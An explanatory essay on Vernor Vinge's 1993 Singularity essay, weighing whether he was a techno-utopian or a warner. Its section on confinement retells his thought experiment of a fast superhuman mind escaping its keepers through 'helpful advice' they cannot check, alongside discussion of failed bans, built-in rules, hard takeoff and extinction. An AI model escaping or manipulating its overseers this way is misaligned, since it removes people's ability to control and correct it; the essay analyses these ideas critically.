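# Vernor Vinge's "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era" and whether he was a techno-utopian

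## What Vinge wrote in 1993 and what he meant by "Post-Human"

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) was an American mathematician, computer scientist and science fiction writer who taught at San Diego State University. His best-known nonfiction work is *The Coming Technological Singularity*, subtitled *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create intelligence greater than their own, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

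Readers have since disagreed about Vinge's attitude toward the future he predicted. Some consider him a techno-utopian, someone who expects technology to bring a near-perfect world and welcomes it for that reason. Others count him among the first to warn about superhuman machines. The essay is only about twelve pages long, and the word "Post-Human" in its subtitle is easy to misread.

Vinge published his first story in 1965 and retired from the university in 2000 to write full-time. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he firmly established his reputation with *True Names* (1981), a novella about hackers who meet in a shared virtual world. Three of his later novels won the Hugo Award, one of science fiction's main prizes. The first, *A Fire Upon the Deep*, came out the year before the NASA talk.

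### The column and the symposium

Vinge recalled that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. It occurred to him there that if anyone ever built a human-equivalent intelligence, the creative drive would soon stop coming from people, and what came next would be in some sense unknowable. He said this in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes in its entry for *Singularity*.

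He then wrote a column of about 900 words for the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls it his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) reproduces the page and treats the column as the first use of the term in its present technological sense.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics and physics, where it means a point at which the equations stop giving usable answers. In the column, Vinge wrote that the arrival of greater minds would be as hard to see past as the "knotted space-time" inside a black hole. For example, he said, writers like him who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

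Ten years later NASA invited him to give a talk on the idea at the Vision-21 symposium, held on 30 and 31 March 1993 at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), its purpose was to stimulate thought about the technologies that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. One attendee contributed a paper proposing to survey and eventually colonise the Milky Way. The organisers chose four keynote speakers who had each made a mark in two different fields: Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the Mars researcher Carol Stoker and the virtual reality pioneer Myron Krueger.

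Vinge spoke on the first day and told an audience with long-term plans that the human era might have thirty years left. He admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away instead of twenty.

### What the Singularity is, and why it should run away

Vinge opened by claiming that we are on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth. Technology would cause this change by creating entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He named this event the Singularity, the point at which such intelligence appears and our older models of the future stop working. He gave four ways it could happen.

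1. People build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
3. The interfaces between people and computers become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since one could fail and another succeed. But he noted that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and in a later reprint he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. A stall in hardware would hurt all four. He grouped networks and interfaces under the name Intelligence Amplification (IA), which means reaching superhuman ability by joining people to computers and networks instead of building a separate AI. In the slides for his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005,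 September 2005* (2005), he had moved biology under IA and given fine-grained distributed systems their own line.

The runaway argument is that progress speeds up once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. This faster progress can produce a still more intelligent entity after a shorter wait, and that entity speeds progress up again.

Vinge compared natural selection with human foresight to show how large the jump could be. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection can work, because the only way to test a change is to try it in the world. Humans can ask "what if?" and test the answers in their heads, so we solve many problems thousands of times faster than evolution does. A machine that ran such simulations much faster would be roughly as far beyond us as we are beyond the lower animals. Vinge thought that developments people had expected to take a million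 years, if they happened at all, would probably arrive in the next century.

The comparison is good evidence that a faster way of testing ideas can change everything, because that has already happened once. But it doesn't show that each generation of minds will find the next one easier to build. If the difficulty of building the next generation grows faster than intelligence does, progress will slow. Vinge said little about this beyond remarking that he saw no reason why progress shouldn't include making better minds. He acknowledged that he had only analogies for what would follow the Singularity.

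In the symposium's closing panel, Geoffrey Landis, the technical chairman, asked how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. According to NASA's transcript, Vinge replied that "design" might be too strong a word. Nobody can design such an algorithm, he said, if that means understanding it as well as you understand a cabinet you have built. But programmers of very large systems were already letting their tools generate partial solutions, using other tools and gut feeling to pick the promising ones, and repeating the process. The makers would not understand the result, but Vinge noted that parents also produce children they don't fully understand.

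This reply resolves the puzzle fairly well. It also fits his idea that the Singularity would begin by surprise. He imagined the researchers protesting that all their previous models had been catatonic and that they had only been tweaking some parameters.

### Von Neumann and Good

The idea was older than Vinge's column, and in the 1993 essay he looked for its precursors. One was a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann, known from a tribute by his colleague Stanislaw Ulam published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster change in technology and ways of life, which seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

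Von Neumann had already described the acceleration and the break in history, and had even used the word "singularity." But Vinge thought von Neumann was talking about ordinary progress going very fast. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the Singularity. Without it, he wrote, we would get a glut of technical riches that we never properly absorbed. He made the same distinction in the *Locus* interview eight years later.

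Vinge's idea is easily confused with von Neumann's. A 1989 story in the magazine *Analog*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, credits Vinge with the idea of the Singularity but describes something much closer to von Neumann's version, a time when change comes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us.

Vinge drew more on the other main precursor, the British statistician I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell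 us how to keep it under control.

This is a more concise version of Vinge's runaway, and Vinge said that Good had captured its essence. But he complained that Good did not pursue the most disturbing consequences. Good wrote as though people would own and use the machine, and Vinge answered that it would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

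### The forecast, and how it might fail

In the abstract, Vinge predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. In the body, he mentioned the writer Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He did not attach a probability to this range.

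Vinge's round figure of thirty years ran out in March 2023, but the window he set is still open in December 2026. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

He based his forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he acknowledged how uncertain the target was. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority there felt that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. The majority agreed with Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own range. But Vinge expected the software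 to be tricky and to involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come only after hardware had substantially overtaken the brain. Taken strictly, that should push his forecast towards the late end of the window.

Another minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If they were right, the computers of 1992 might have fallen short of the human brain by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap closes in about fifteen years and a ten-billionfold gap in about fifty, which would put parity in the early 2040s.

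Vinge counted this among the reasons the Singularity might never come. He also named two "widely respected" arguments against thinking machines. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that human understanding involves something no computation can reproduce. The philosopher John Searle holds that running a program, however well, does not amount to understanding anything.

He arguably conceded too much. Searle's argument concerns whether a machine understands, but a machine that designed better machines without understanding them would still set off the runaway. Penrose's objection is a bigger problem because it would limit what a computer can do. Neither applies to the biological route or the one through interfaces, where a human mind already supplies the understanding.

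The failure he described in most detail is an engineering one. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work it required. We would have very powerful machines but no way to improve them further, and nothing would ever "wake up". This scenario removes the key step in the runaway argument, that progress in design speeds up further design. The general levelling-off did not come on that schedule, and computing power kept growing.

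Such a world would not look like a failure to the people in it. Vinge said it would probably seem a golden age, and also an end of progress. He had in mind the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book *The Coming of the Golden Age* predicts a future of that kind. Stent himself named the development of transhuman intelligence as enough to overturn his prediction, so the two men agreed about what the question turned on. Vinge kept thinking about the alternative, too. In 2007 he gave a talk to the Long Now Foundation under the title *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?*

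### "Post-Human" names an era

The word "Post-Human" appears six times in the essay, counting the subtitle, always as an adjective. It describes an era four times, a domain once and a world once. Vinge never calls anyone "a post-human". He describes the beings who come after us mostly as "superhuman" and sometimes as "transhuman".

Vinge first used "Post-Human" in the body of the essay when discussing science fiction. He wrote that galactic empires might once have seemed a Post-Human domain, and that now even interplanetary ones did. He meant the part of the future in which people are no longer the main actors and a human author can no longer follow events. He next used the term when he asked what the world would be like a month or two after the Singularity, or perhaps a day or two. He answered that we would be in the Post-Human era, and the only comparison he could offer was the rise of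 humankind. He repeated the comparison in a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, saying that machines smarter than any human would end the human era much as our own rise changed the animal kingdom, with humans now in the animals' position.

Vinge's remaining uses of the term cover a wide range of outcomes. He asked how bad the Post-Human era could be, and one of his answers was physical extinction, so the era might have no humans in it. He also wrote that in a Post-Human world, some machines of merely human ability might be the nearest thing left to what we now call human. Later he imagined the best case, in which humans become their own successors and treat those who stay unaltered kindly. He called that era Post-Human too, and said it would be strange even if it came about benignly. In all these cases, humans as we know them no longer lead, which Vinge described as the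 passing of humankind from centre stage.

Unlike Vinge, transhumanists, who favour using technology to extend human abilities, usually use "posthuman" to mean a person whom technology has enhanced so far that "human" no longer fits. Becoming one is usually a goal for them. Moravec described such a person at the same symposium, though without using the word. His workshop paper, which NASA printed in the proceedings, describes a human mind that moves into a computer and then replaces its parts with better ones until it is wonderfully clear-thinking and no longer human in any sense.

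Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge* (2002) used the noun when it recommended Vinge's essay as a paper about "post-humans" who become too intelligent to interact with the people who came before them.

The subtitle, *How to Survive in the Post-Human Era*, makes little sense on that reading, because it would be advice for people who had already become what they hoped to be. With Vinge's own meaning, the subtitle is about how humans can survive if something else is going to lead. In the abstract, Vinge also asks whether people can avoid such progress and, if they can't, whether they can guide events so as to survive.

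The two senses overlap. Interfaces and biology both lead to enhanced people, so a posthuman in the transhumanist sense could be the leading intelligence of the Post-Human era. So could a machine, or a network that became intelligent. Vinge's term doesn't specify which, or imply that the era will be a good one.

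## The case that the essay is a warning

Readers who take the essay as a warning can point to its abstract, where Vinge asks whether the Singularity can be avoided and, if not, whether it can be guided so that people survive. His language also supports this reading. He called the change "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and wrote that from the 1960s to the 1980s "recognition of the cataclysm spread". He then considered three ways people might protect themselves, which were banning the technology, confining the machines and building rules into them, and rejected each one.

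### Why a ban would fail

Vinge thought the Singularity could be avoided only if it was impossible. In comments written in 2003 and included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he said the strongest reason to think it might be impossible was that people might build powerful enough hardware but never manage to organise the software. He suggested, half joking, that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware's power would then add the same amount of effectiveness, so exponential progress in chips would give only steady progress in what they could do.

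Vinge wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He predicted that progress would continue even if every government understood the "threat" (the quotation marks are his) and was in deadly fear of it. Science fiction had already imagined bans, such as the law in Frank Herbert's *Dune* against building a machine in the likeness of the human mind. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law or custom against it only ensures that someone else gets there first.

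This argument works if advances reward whoever makes them, if rivals can make them too, and if nobody can reliably catch those who break a ban. Vinge did not defend the last assumption. The record of other bans is mixed. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and secretly ran a huge programme to make them, as Vinge would have predicted, but most countries seem to have kept to the convention. Automation is probably harder to ban than biological weapons because nearly every step towards it has a peaceful use that people will pay for.

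The claim about rewards also fits badly with Vinge's view that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool. If he is right about that, the country that builds it first hasn't won anything, and a government in deadly fear of it would know that. His best reply is that he wrote of "every advance", and each step short of superhumanity does serve its owner. He also expected the last step to surprise even the researchers who took it. So his argument is strong against a ban on automation in general, but weaker against a ban on some final step that everyone can recognise in advance.

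A recent proposal gives a partial test. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the AI company OpenAI, called on AI labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI also says it paused work on its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". Vinge described this competitive pressure, although OpenAI did pause. The labs have not yet agreed to the proposal, and Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied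 for the rival company Anthropic that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in the one OpenAI favours. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, which is close to Vinge's own reason. Even a working agreement on OpenAI's terms would permit superhuman machines once the safeguards were good enough, so it would guide the Singularity more than prevent it.

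### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

If people can't prevent superhuman machines, they might try to contain them, but Vinge considered confinement "intrinsically impractical". He took the idea of containment from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) is about how far technology, especially nanotechnology, might go. In Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligences were coming soon and threatened the human status quo, but thought that people could restrain such machines with physical barriers or built-in rules, examine what they produced and use it safely. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

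Vinge used a thought experiment to argue against physical confinement. In it, you are locked in your house with only a limited data link to your masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than you do. If one of them spends ten seconds reading your message, you wait nearly four months for a reaction. Five years for you is less than three minutes for them. Vinge had little doubt that, over a period of years by your clock, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.

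This prisoner has only weak superhumanity, meaning a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Vinge guessed that it would burn out in a few weeks of outside time, and three weeks would be about 57,000 years for it. It might burn out even sooner, since he wrote later in the essay that a mind whose capacity never grows would come to look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which is a day or two of outside time here. The discrepancy doesn't weaken his case, because the prisoner needs only minutes to escape. A mind with strong superhumanity, as far beyond ours as ours is beyond a dog's, would presumably be even harder to contain.

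The prisoner gets out by giving "helpful advice", which the keepers follow without noticing one of its consequences. (The later reprint has only "a way to escape", which loses this point.) So the thought experiment depends on keepers who act on advice they can't fully check, and on a prisoner who wants to leave. A person locked in a house would naturally want to leave, but a machine might not, and Vinge gave no reason why it would.

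There are other objections to the argument that a confined mind would escape. A prisoner with a narrow data link and centuries between replies has time to form many theories about its keepers but gets too little information to test more than a few. The keepers control the hardware, so they could run the mind at ordinary human speed. They could also ask only for things that are easy to check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify line by line.

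All these precautions make the machine less useful, which gives rivals a reason to drop them. An adviser that is slow or produces only proofs is less useful to a company or an army than one that answers any question at full speed. "Intrinsically" is therefore too strong. Vinge gave good reasons to think that people will struggle to contain a fast mind while getting the full benefit of its advice, but he did not show that a patient keeper with no competitors would fail to contain it.

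### Why rules would lose to competitors

Drexler's other kind of confinement was to build rules into the machine's mind. Vinge compared them to Isaac Asimov's Laws, which forbid the robots in Asimov's stories to harm people and require them to obey. He called this a wonderful dream, in which a willing slave with a thousand times your abilities could satisfy your every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. He added "(whatever that means)" after "safe wish", so he had noticed that somebody would have to define it.

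Vinge argued that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would favour the more dangerous versions.

This argument assumes that making a machine safe greatly reduces its ability, and that people will choose ability over safety. Vinge didn't estimate how much ability would be lost. If the loss is small, laws or customers' caution could be enough to make people choose the safer machine. Some restrictions also make a machine more valuable, since few people want to buy one that might turn against them.

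Amodei argues that competition can even improve safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he has an interest in this being true, and he accepts that commercial competition also drives standards down. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concluded that the labs need to slow down and that some of the coordination this requires will need government support. So he doesn't expect competition alone to make AI development safe.

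Vinge's arguments against a ban and against rules both depend on competition. His argument against physical confinement also depends on it if the people confining the machine take sensible precautions. An agreement that bound everyone able to build these machines would weaken all three arguments. The largest gap in the warning is that he dismissed such an agreement in a few sentences, without discussing how governments might monitor or enforce it.

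### Extinction, and something he thought might be worse

Vinge replied to Good that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be our tool than we are the tools of rabbits. The comparison illustrates why a less able creature shouldn't expect to stay in charge, but it is imperfect because rabbits did not design us. People would choose at least some of the machine's goals, and if they chose well, it might go on serving them even though it was far cleverer. Vinge's reply is therefore only as strong as his argument that competition will defeat the rules.

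Vinge asked how bad the Post-Human era could be if people could neither prevent nor confine the Singularity, and answered, "Well ... pretty bad." One possibility was the physical extinction of the human race. He did not describe how this would happen, and his closest example involved no hatred of people. It was a remark about nanotechnology, which he attributed to Drexler, that given everything the technology could do, governments might simply decide they no longer needed citizens.

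Vinge added that extinction might not be the scariest outcome, and he asked readers to think of the different ways we relate to animals. A Post-Human world would still have plenty of work for minds of roughly human ability, such as running a single device or handling the lower functions of a much larger mind. He drew on the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's description of a mind as a society of many simpler parts, and suggested that some parts of a strongly superhuman mind might be as capable as a person. Some of these human-level minds would only process signals, and Vinge compared them to whales. Others might closely resemble people, except for a single-minded devotion to their work that would get them committed to a mental hospital today.

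He did not explain why this is worse than extinction. Presumably it would be worse because something close to a person would still exist, perhaps in enormous numbers, with no life beyond its task. These servants would probably not be biological, so Vinge was worrying about harm to minds made by people or their successors, as well as harm to people.

Vinge's scenario assumes "self-aware daemons" (a daemon is a program that runs in the background), but he never said what the self-awareness would be for. A designer far more intelligent than we are might be able to get the same work done with parts that are not aware of anything, in which case nobody would suffer.

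The only protection Vinge mentioned was a moral rule. He remembered Good proposing a "Meta-Golden Rule", which he paraphrased as treating your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and admitted that most of his friends didn't believe it because it is hard to say what the stronger side gains. He hoped that if humans could follow the rule, that would be some evidence that such kindness is plausible. He thought the advice might have come too late.

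### The avalanche

Vinge argued that the Singularity was inevitable, given how competitive humans are and what technology makes possible. But he also wrote that "we are the initiators", and that even the largest avalanche starts with small things. In his view, people are free to set the initial conditions and to make things happen in ways that are "less inimical than others".

The image offers limited comfort, because a skier can decide where and when to set off an avalanche but can't steer the snow afterwards. If small causes have huge effects, a well-meant push can do as much damage as a careless one. Vinge acknowledged that it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge is.

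In the comments from 2003, Vinge added that foresight might matter only if the change is slow. In a "soft takeoff" the transition takes decades, perhaps more than a century, and people have time to plan and experiment. In a "hard takeoff" the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, which he thought would be very hard to plan for. The most nightmarish version he could think of was an arms race between two countries, each with a secret program on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Decades' worth of espionage might happen in the last few hours, with all human judgment surrendered to some very destructive goals. In that case, the same rivalry that defeats a ban would also take away the time people need to steer the change.

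### Intelligence Amplification as the safer path

Vinge proposed to nudge events through more work on Intelligence Amplification (IA). He thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhumanity than building a separate AI, since evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans. He believed a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. IA would also let people take part in the coming change.

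He listed eleven lines of research, from art made by people and machines together to experiments on animal embryos. One was to allow teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost every human player, but few people had studied what a human could do with such a program. Vinge hoped these tournaments would encourage that research, as earlier ones had encouraged work on chess programs. By 2003 he could point to Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, who had developed matches between computer-assisted players. Chess engines have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, which suggests that people may be useful on such teams only for a while.

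Another project was to connect people over local networks so that a team is more effective than its individual members. Vinge wanted designers to treat the group as a "combination organism" and to write something like rules of order for it, which would separate each member's expertise from their ego. He added that in a political meeting the same software would enforce the power of whoever made the rules. He thought the fastest progress was in using the Internet as a combined human and machine tool, and said this might bring us to the Singularity before anything else did.

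Vinge thought all this research led towards the Singularity, yet he said explicitly that he was not asking anyone to ignore AI or give it less money. This seems to count against reading the essay as a warning, since people who warn of a danger usually want somebody to stop. But it fits his view that a country or laboratory that holds back only lets a competitor go first.

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". After reviewing his proposals, he could say only that they deserved consideration and might give us more options. He found some of them a little scary on their face. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individual humans creates "a rather sinister elite".

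Vinge also worried that those humans would bring their evolved aggression with them. He wrote that millions of years of evolution have made us see competition as deadly, though much of that deadliness may be unnecessary in a world where losers copy the winners' tricks and join their enterprises. He thought a creature built from scratch might be more benign than one "with a kernel based on fang and talon". This counts against IA, and it is the only point in the essay where a separate AI looks like the safer choice. But the argument is incomplete, because evolution gave humans affection and cooperation as well as aggression, and a machine built from scratch would have none of these unless somebody put them there.

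Vinge noted that even if the Internet woke up together with all of humanity, and no elite held more power than everyone else, the result could still look like a nightmare. He cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the population of Earth.

The essay offers little guidance on how to survive. In the abstract, Vinge promised only "some possible answers (and some further dangers)", which is more accurate than his subtitle. He told governments that a ban would not work and gave them nothing to try instead. He gave computer scientists plenty of projects, but none meant to find out whether the resulting mind would treat people well. The closest is a proposal for decision-support systems in which users guide the program as much as it informs them. He gave no advice to people who want to stay as they are, and they would have to rely on the kindness of whoever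 comes next.

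## The case that Vinge was an optimist

Vinge called himself an optimist in the essay, but he also admitted that he was nervous. He wrote that "for all my rampant technological optimism" he sometimes thought he would be more comfortable if the Singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty. The quoted phrase makes him sound more confident on its own than it does in the full sentence.

Vinge was nervous about how soon the Singularity might come, but he called the events themselves "transcendental". He returned to the point some two decades later, when the interviewer Richard Marshall suggested in *time will tell* that his scenarios were pretty depressing. Vinge disagreed. He thought most people would have "warm and happy feelings" about the Singularity if they expected it in 100,000 years, as the result of long human striving, and that it unsettles them because it may come before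 they retire.

Vinge also found one version of the future very attractive, though he didn't expect it to happen. After arguing that built-in rules would lose to competition, he imagined a world where they worked. It would be a universe we never really understood, "but filled with benevolent gods", and he added that one of his wishes might be to become one of them.

### The best case, and why it troubled him

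Near the end of the essay, Vinge imagined that people could "tailor the Singularity" to fulfill their most extravagant hopes. Humans would become their own successors, and remembering their origins would temper any injustice. They would treat unaltered people kindly, perhaps even letting them appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. It could be a golden age in which progress continued, unlike the one Stent predicted. People could live forever, or at least for as long as they could make the universe last.

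A techno-utopian could hardly ask for more. But Vinge then raised problems that even perfect planning would not remove.

One problem Vinge saw was with immortality. He thought a mind that never grows would end up repeating itself like a tape loop. The most chilling picture he knew of this was Larry Niven's story "The Ethics of Madness", which includes a character who lives for more than 100,000 years. A mind that keeps growing avoids the loop, but Vinge asked what "fellow-feeling" it could have, looking back, with the soul it used to be.

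Vinge discussed this in more detail in *Singular Visionary*, his *Wired* interview with Kelly (1995). He said his dream was to be a whole lot smarter and live forever, but that trying to define this precisely might make it sound like many people's idea of Hell. If you became a million times bigger, he said, the new creature would resemble you about as much as you resemble your zygote, and that was beginning to sound like death again. Kelly answered that it sounded like birth, and asked whether a zygote dies to become a person. Vinge replied by comparing a person's essence to a thimble of indigo dye. If you pour it into a bathtub, the water is still pretty blue, and if you pour the bathtub into a swimming pool, you can still see some of the blue, but in the end it is like emptying the thimble into the Atlantic.

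Kelly's objection is a good one, but a zygote has no wishes or memories to lose, whereas a person who hopes for immortality does. A better defence is that each stage could remember and care about the one before it. Vinge accepted this for ordinary lives, saying in a 2012 interview that the magazine Lightspeed reprinted that adults share "a community of self-interest" with the five-year-olds they once were. He left open whether such links are enough for a person to survive endless growth, even if the last self has almost nothing in common with the first, or whether survival depends on how much of the present person remains.

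The other problem was where one self ends and another begins. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech or writing. They might copy and merge pieces of ego, and a self-awareness might grow or shrink to fit the problem it was working on. He wrote that this could be seen as matching our happiest dreams, in which "we can truly know one another", or as a lot like his worst case. He didn't explain the resemblance to the worst case, but a self that has shrunk to fit one task is hard to tell apart from the single-minded servants he described earlier.

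Vinge concluded that the new era is too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which he thought assumes isolated, unchanging minds with only narrow links between them. This is partly right. Murder, theft and promises all depend on knowing where one person stops and another starts, so it is unclear what they would mean for minds that merge and split. But pain would be bad in any mind, however closely it was connected to others. His argument is therefore a reason to suspend judgment about the best case but not about the worst, which he himself called "pretty bad".

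This third position contains more hope than dread. Vinge thought some notions of ethics would still apply, and he saw hints of them in Good's Meta-Golden Rule and perhaps in rules for distinguishing self from others by the bandwidth of their connection. He also wrote that much of what we value, such as knowledge, memory and thought, "need never be lost". He ended the essay by agreeing with the physicist Freeman Dyson that God is what mind becomes once it has outgrown our comprehension, an ending that someone who mainly dreaded the Singularity would probably not have chosen.

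Vinge also seems to have used "optimism" to mean confidence in how much technology can do. Someone can have that confidence and still doubt that the result will be good. He told Kelly that "sufficiently radical optimism" about what is technically feasible raises the most fundamental questions about consciousness, identity and desire. In 2012 he said that the prospect of getting what humans have always wanted "pushes optimism to the point" where it reasonably makes people nervous.

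### Likely, but not certain

Someone could sound like an optimist about the Singularity by claiming that it is likely, that it could go well, or that it will go well. Vinge clearly thought it was likely and could go well. It is harder to say whether he thought it would go well.

Vinge was careful even about how likely the Singularity was. In 1997 he told the artist Natasha Vita-More that it was not a certainty, "simply one of the more plausible scenarios". Her husband, the transhumanist philosopher Max More, quotes the interview in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (2024). In a 2003 interview with Blaschke for the magazine *Strange Horizons*, Vinge said that people would very likely be able to create beings smarter than themselves fairly soon, but also that the Singularity "may not happen at all".

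In his *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge advised an audience of computer professionals not to buy "a single grand projection" and gave them four scenarios:

- Semiconductor technology fails everywhere and the computers stop.
- Progress levels off, and programmers work with old software forever.
- The Singularity happens.
- Computers make law enforcement ubiquitous.

Vinge called the Singularity "the most likely of the non-disasters". He also worried about the first scenario, because people happily ignore a catastrophic risk they can't quantify if the behaviour behind it keeps bringing greater rewards. He suggested encouraging hobbyists who build things without semiconductors, since their skills might save civilisation.

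In his 2007 Long Now talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge repeated his judgment about the Singularity, calling it "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He said the same in his notes for a 2010 talk at an AI conference, and kept to his original dates. The claim is weaker than it sounds because it leaves open how likely a catastrophe is. Someone who thought there was a 60% chance of catastrophe and a 25% chance of the Singularity could truthfully make it. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, his summary of the 2007 talk, Stewart Brand left out "non-catastrophic" and wrote that Vinge considered the Singularity "the most likely outcome".

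Most of the 2007 talk was about what would happen if the software never worked well enough. Vinge pictured nerds in old people's homes in 2040, asking plaintively where the Singularity was. He then described three longer-term futures. In one, countries return to Cold War nuclear planning. In another, the "Golden Age", the population falls peacefully and everyone has a high standard of living. In the third, the "Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses in disasters and recovers. He feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than the Golden Age, and he thought self-sufficient settlements away from Earth were humanity's best hope for long-term survival. Someone with a general faith that technology will bring a near-perfect world would not reach those conclusions.

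### Hopeful if it is slow

Vinge's hopes for the Singularity depended largely on how fast it happened. In his September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change, he saw "many reasons to be hopeful" about a soft takeoff, but found it "very difficult to muster optimism" about a hard one, which might be over in less than 100 hours. He saw reasons to think a hard takeoff was plausible, or even likely. He reminded the audience that the Singularity could be a catastrophe and asked what people could do to make the bad versions less likely.

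Vinge explained why he took a hard takeoff seriously in a 2008 interview, which Orban (2024) published after Vinge's death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*. "The faster it happens, the more uncomfortable I am about it," he said. Most of his friends found a transition of a hundred hours unbelievable. Vinge answered with his old analogy of the rise of humankind, in which even Stone Age hunters would have seemed unnaturally fast to other animals. He also mentioned the Slammer worm, a malicious program that he remembered reaching nearly all its available targets on the internet within about 20 minutes. A superhuman intelligence on a network might therefore bootstrap itself in an afternoon.

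The comparison with early humans is better than the one with the worm, because the worm only copied itself, and copying a program is much easier than improving one.

Vinge's main reason for hope was the number of people who could help. He told Orban that hundreds of millions of people were already connected, that almost all of them meant well, and that together they were wiser than any elite. In the 2005 talk, he had argued that Intelligence Amplification could help researchers keep up with events as the runaway approached. He said nobody could ban secret military work on it, so public research deserved much more encouragement.

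This is a good plan for a transition that takes years, but in one that takes a hundred hours, the crowd would have no time to advise anyone. Vinge's trust in connected humanity therefore supports optimism mainly about the slow scenario.

### "Probably a very good thing"

The most optimistic title attached to Vinge is *Vernor Vinge: We Can Surpass the Wildest Dreams of Optimism*, a podcast interview Danaylov published in April 2011. The title reads like a quotation from Vinge, but Danaylov's introduction neither quotes the words nor gives their context. It does list "our chances to survive" among the topics. Even if Vinge said exactly what the title says, he was claiming only that such an outcome is possible.

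In August 2011, Ottinger asked Vinge in *A Chat with Vernor Vinge* whether the Singularity was more likely to be good or bad for humans. Vinge replied that the consequences were "essentially unknowable". He said they could be so extremely positive that they would raise basic questions about things humans have always yearned for, such as immortality.

Vinge went further with Marshall, probably a few months later, when he said, "I think the Singularity would probably be a very good thing for humanity." He also said that disasters related to this progress were possible but were not the most likely bad things that could happen to the human race.

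Vinge gave Marshall several reasons for optimism. Only one or two of the five routes he now listed relied on machines alone. The routes through interfaces, the internet and biology would let people guide the transition and ensure that both physical humans and humanlike minds survived. He expected several kinds of mind to succeed and did not think the first to arrive would wipe out the rest, because "the costs of living are low and the profit from cooperation is very high". He expressed a similar hope in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, observing that trade already leads people to trust strangers thousands of miles away and that friendship need not be limited to our own species.

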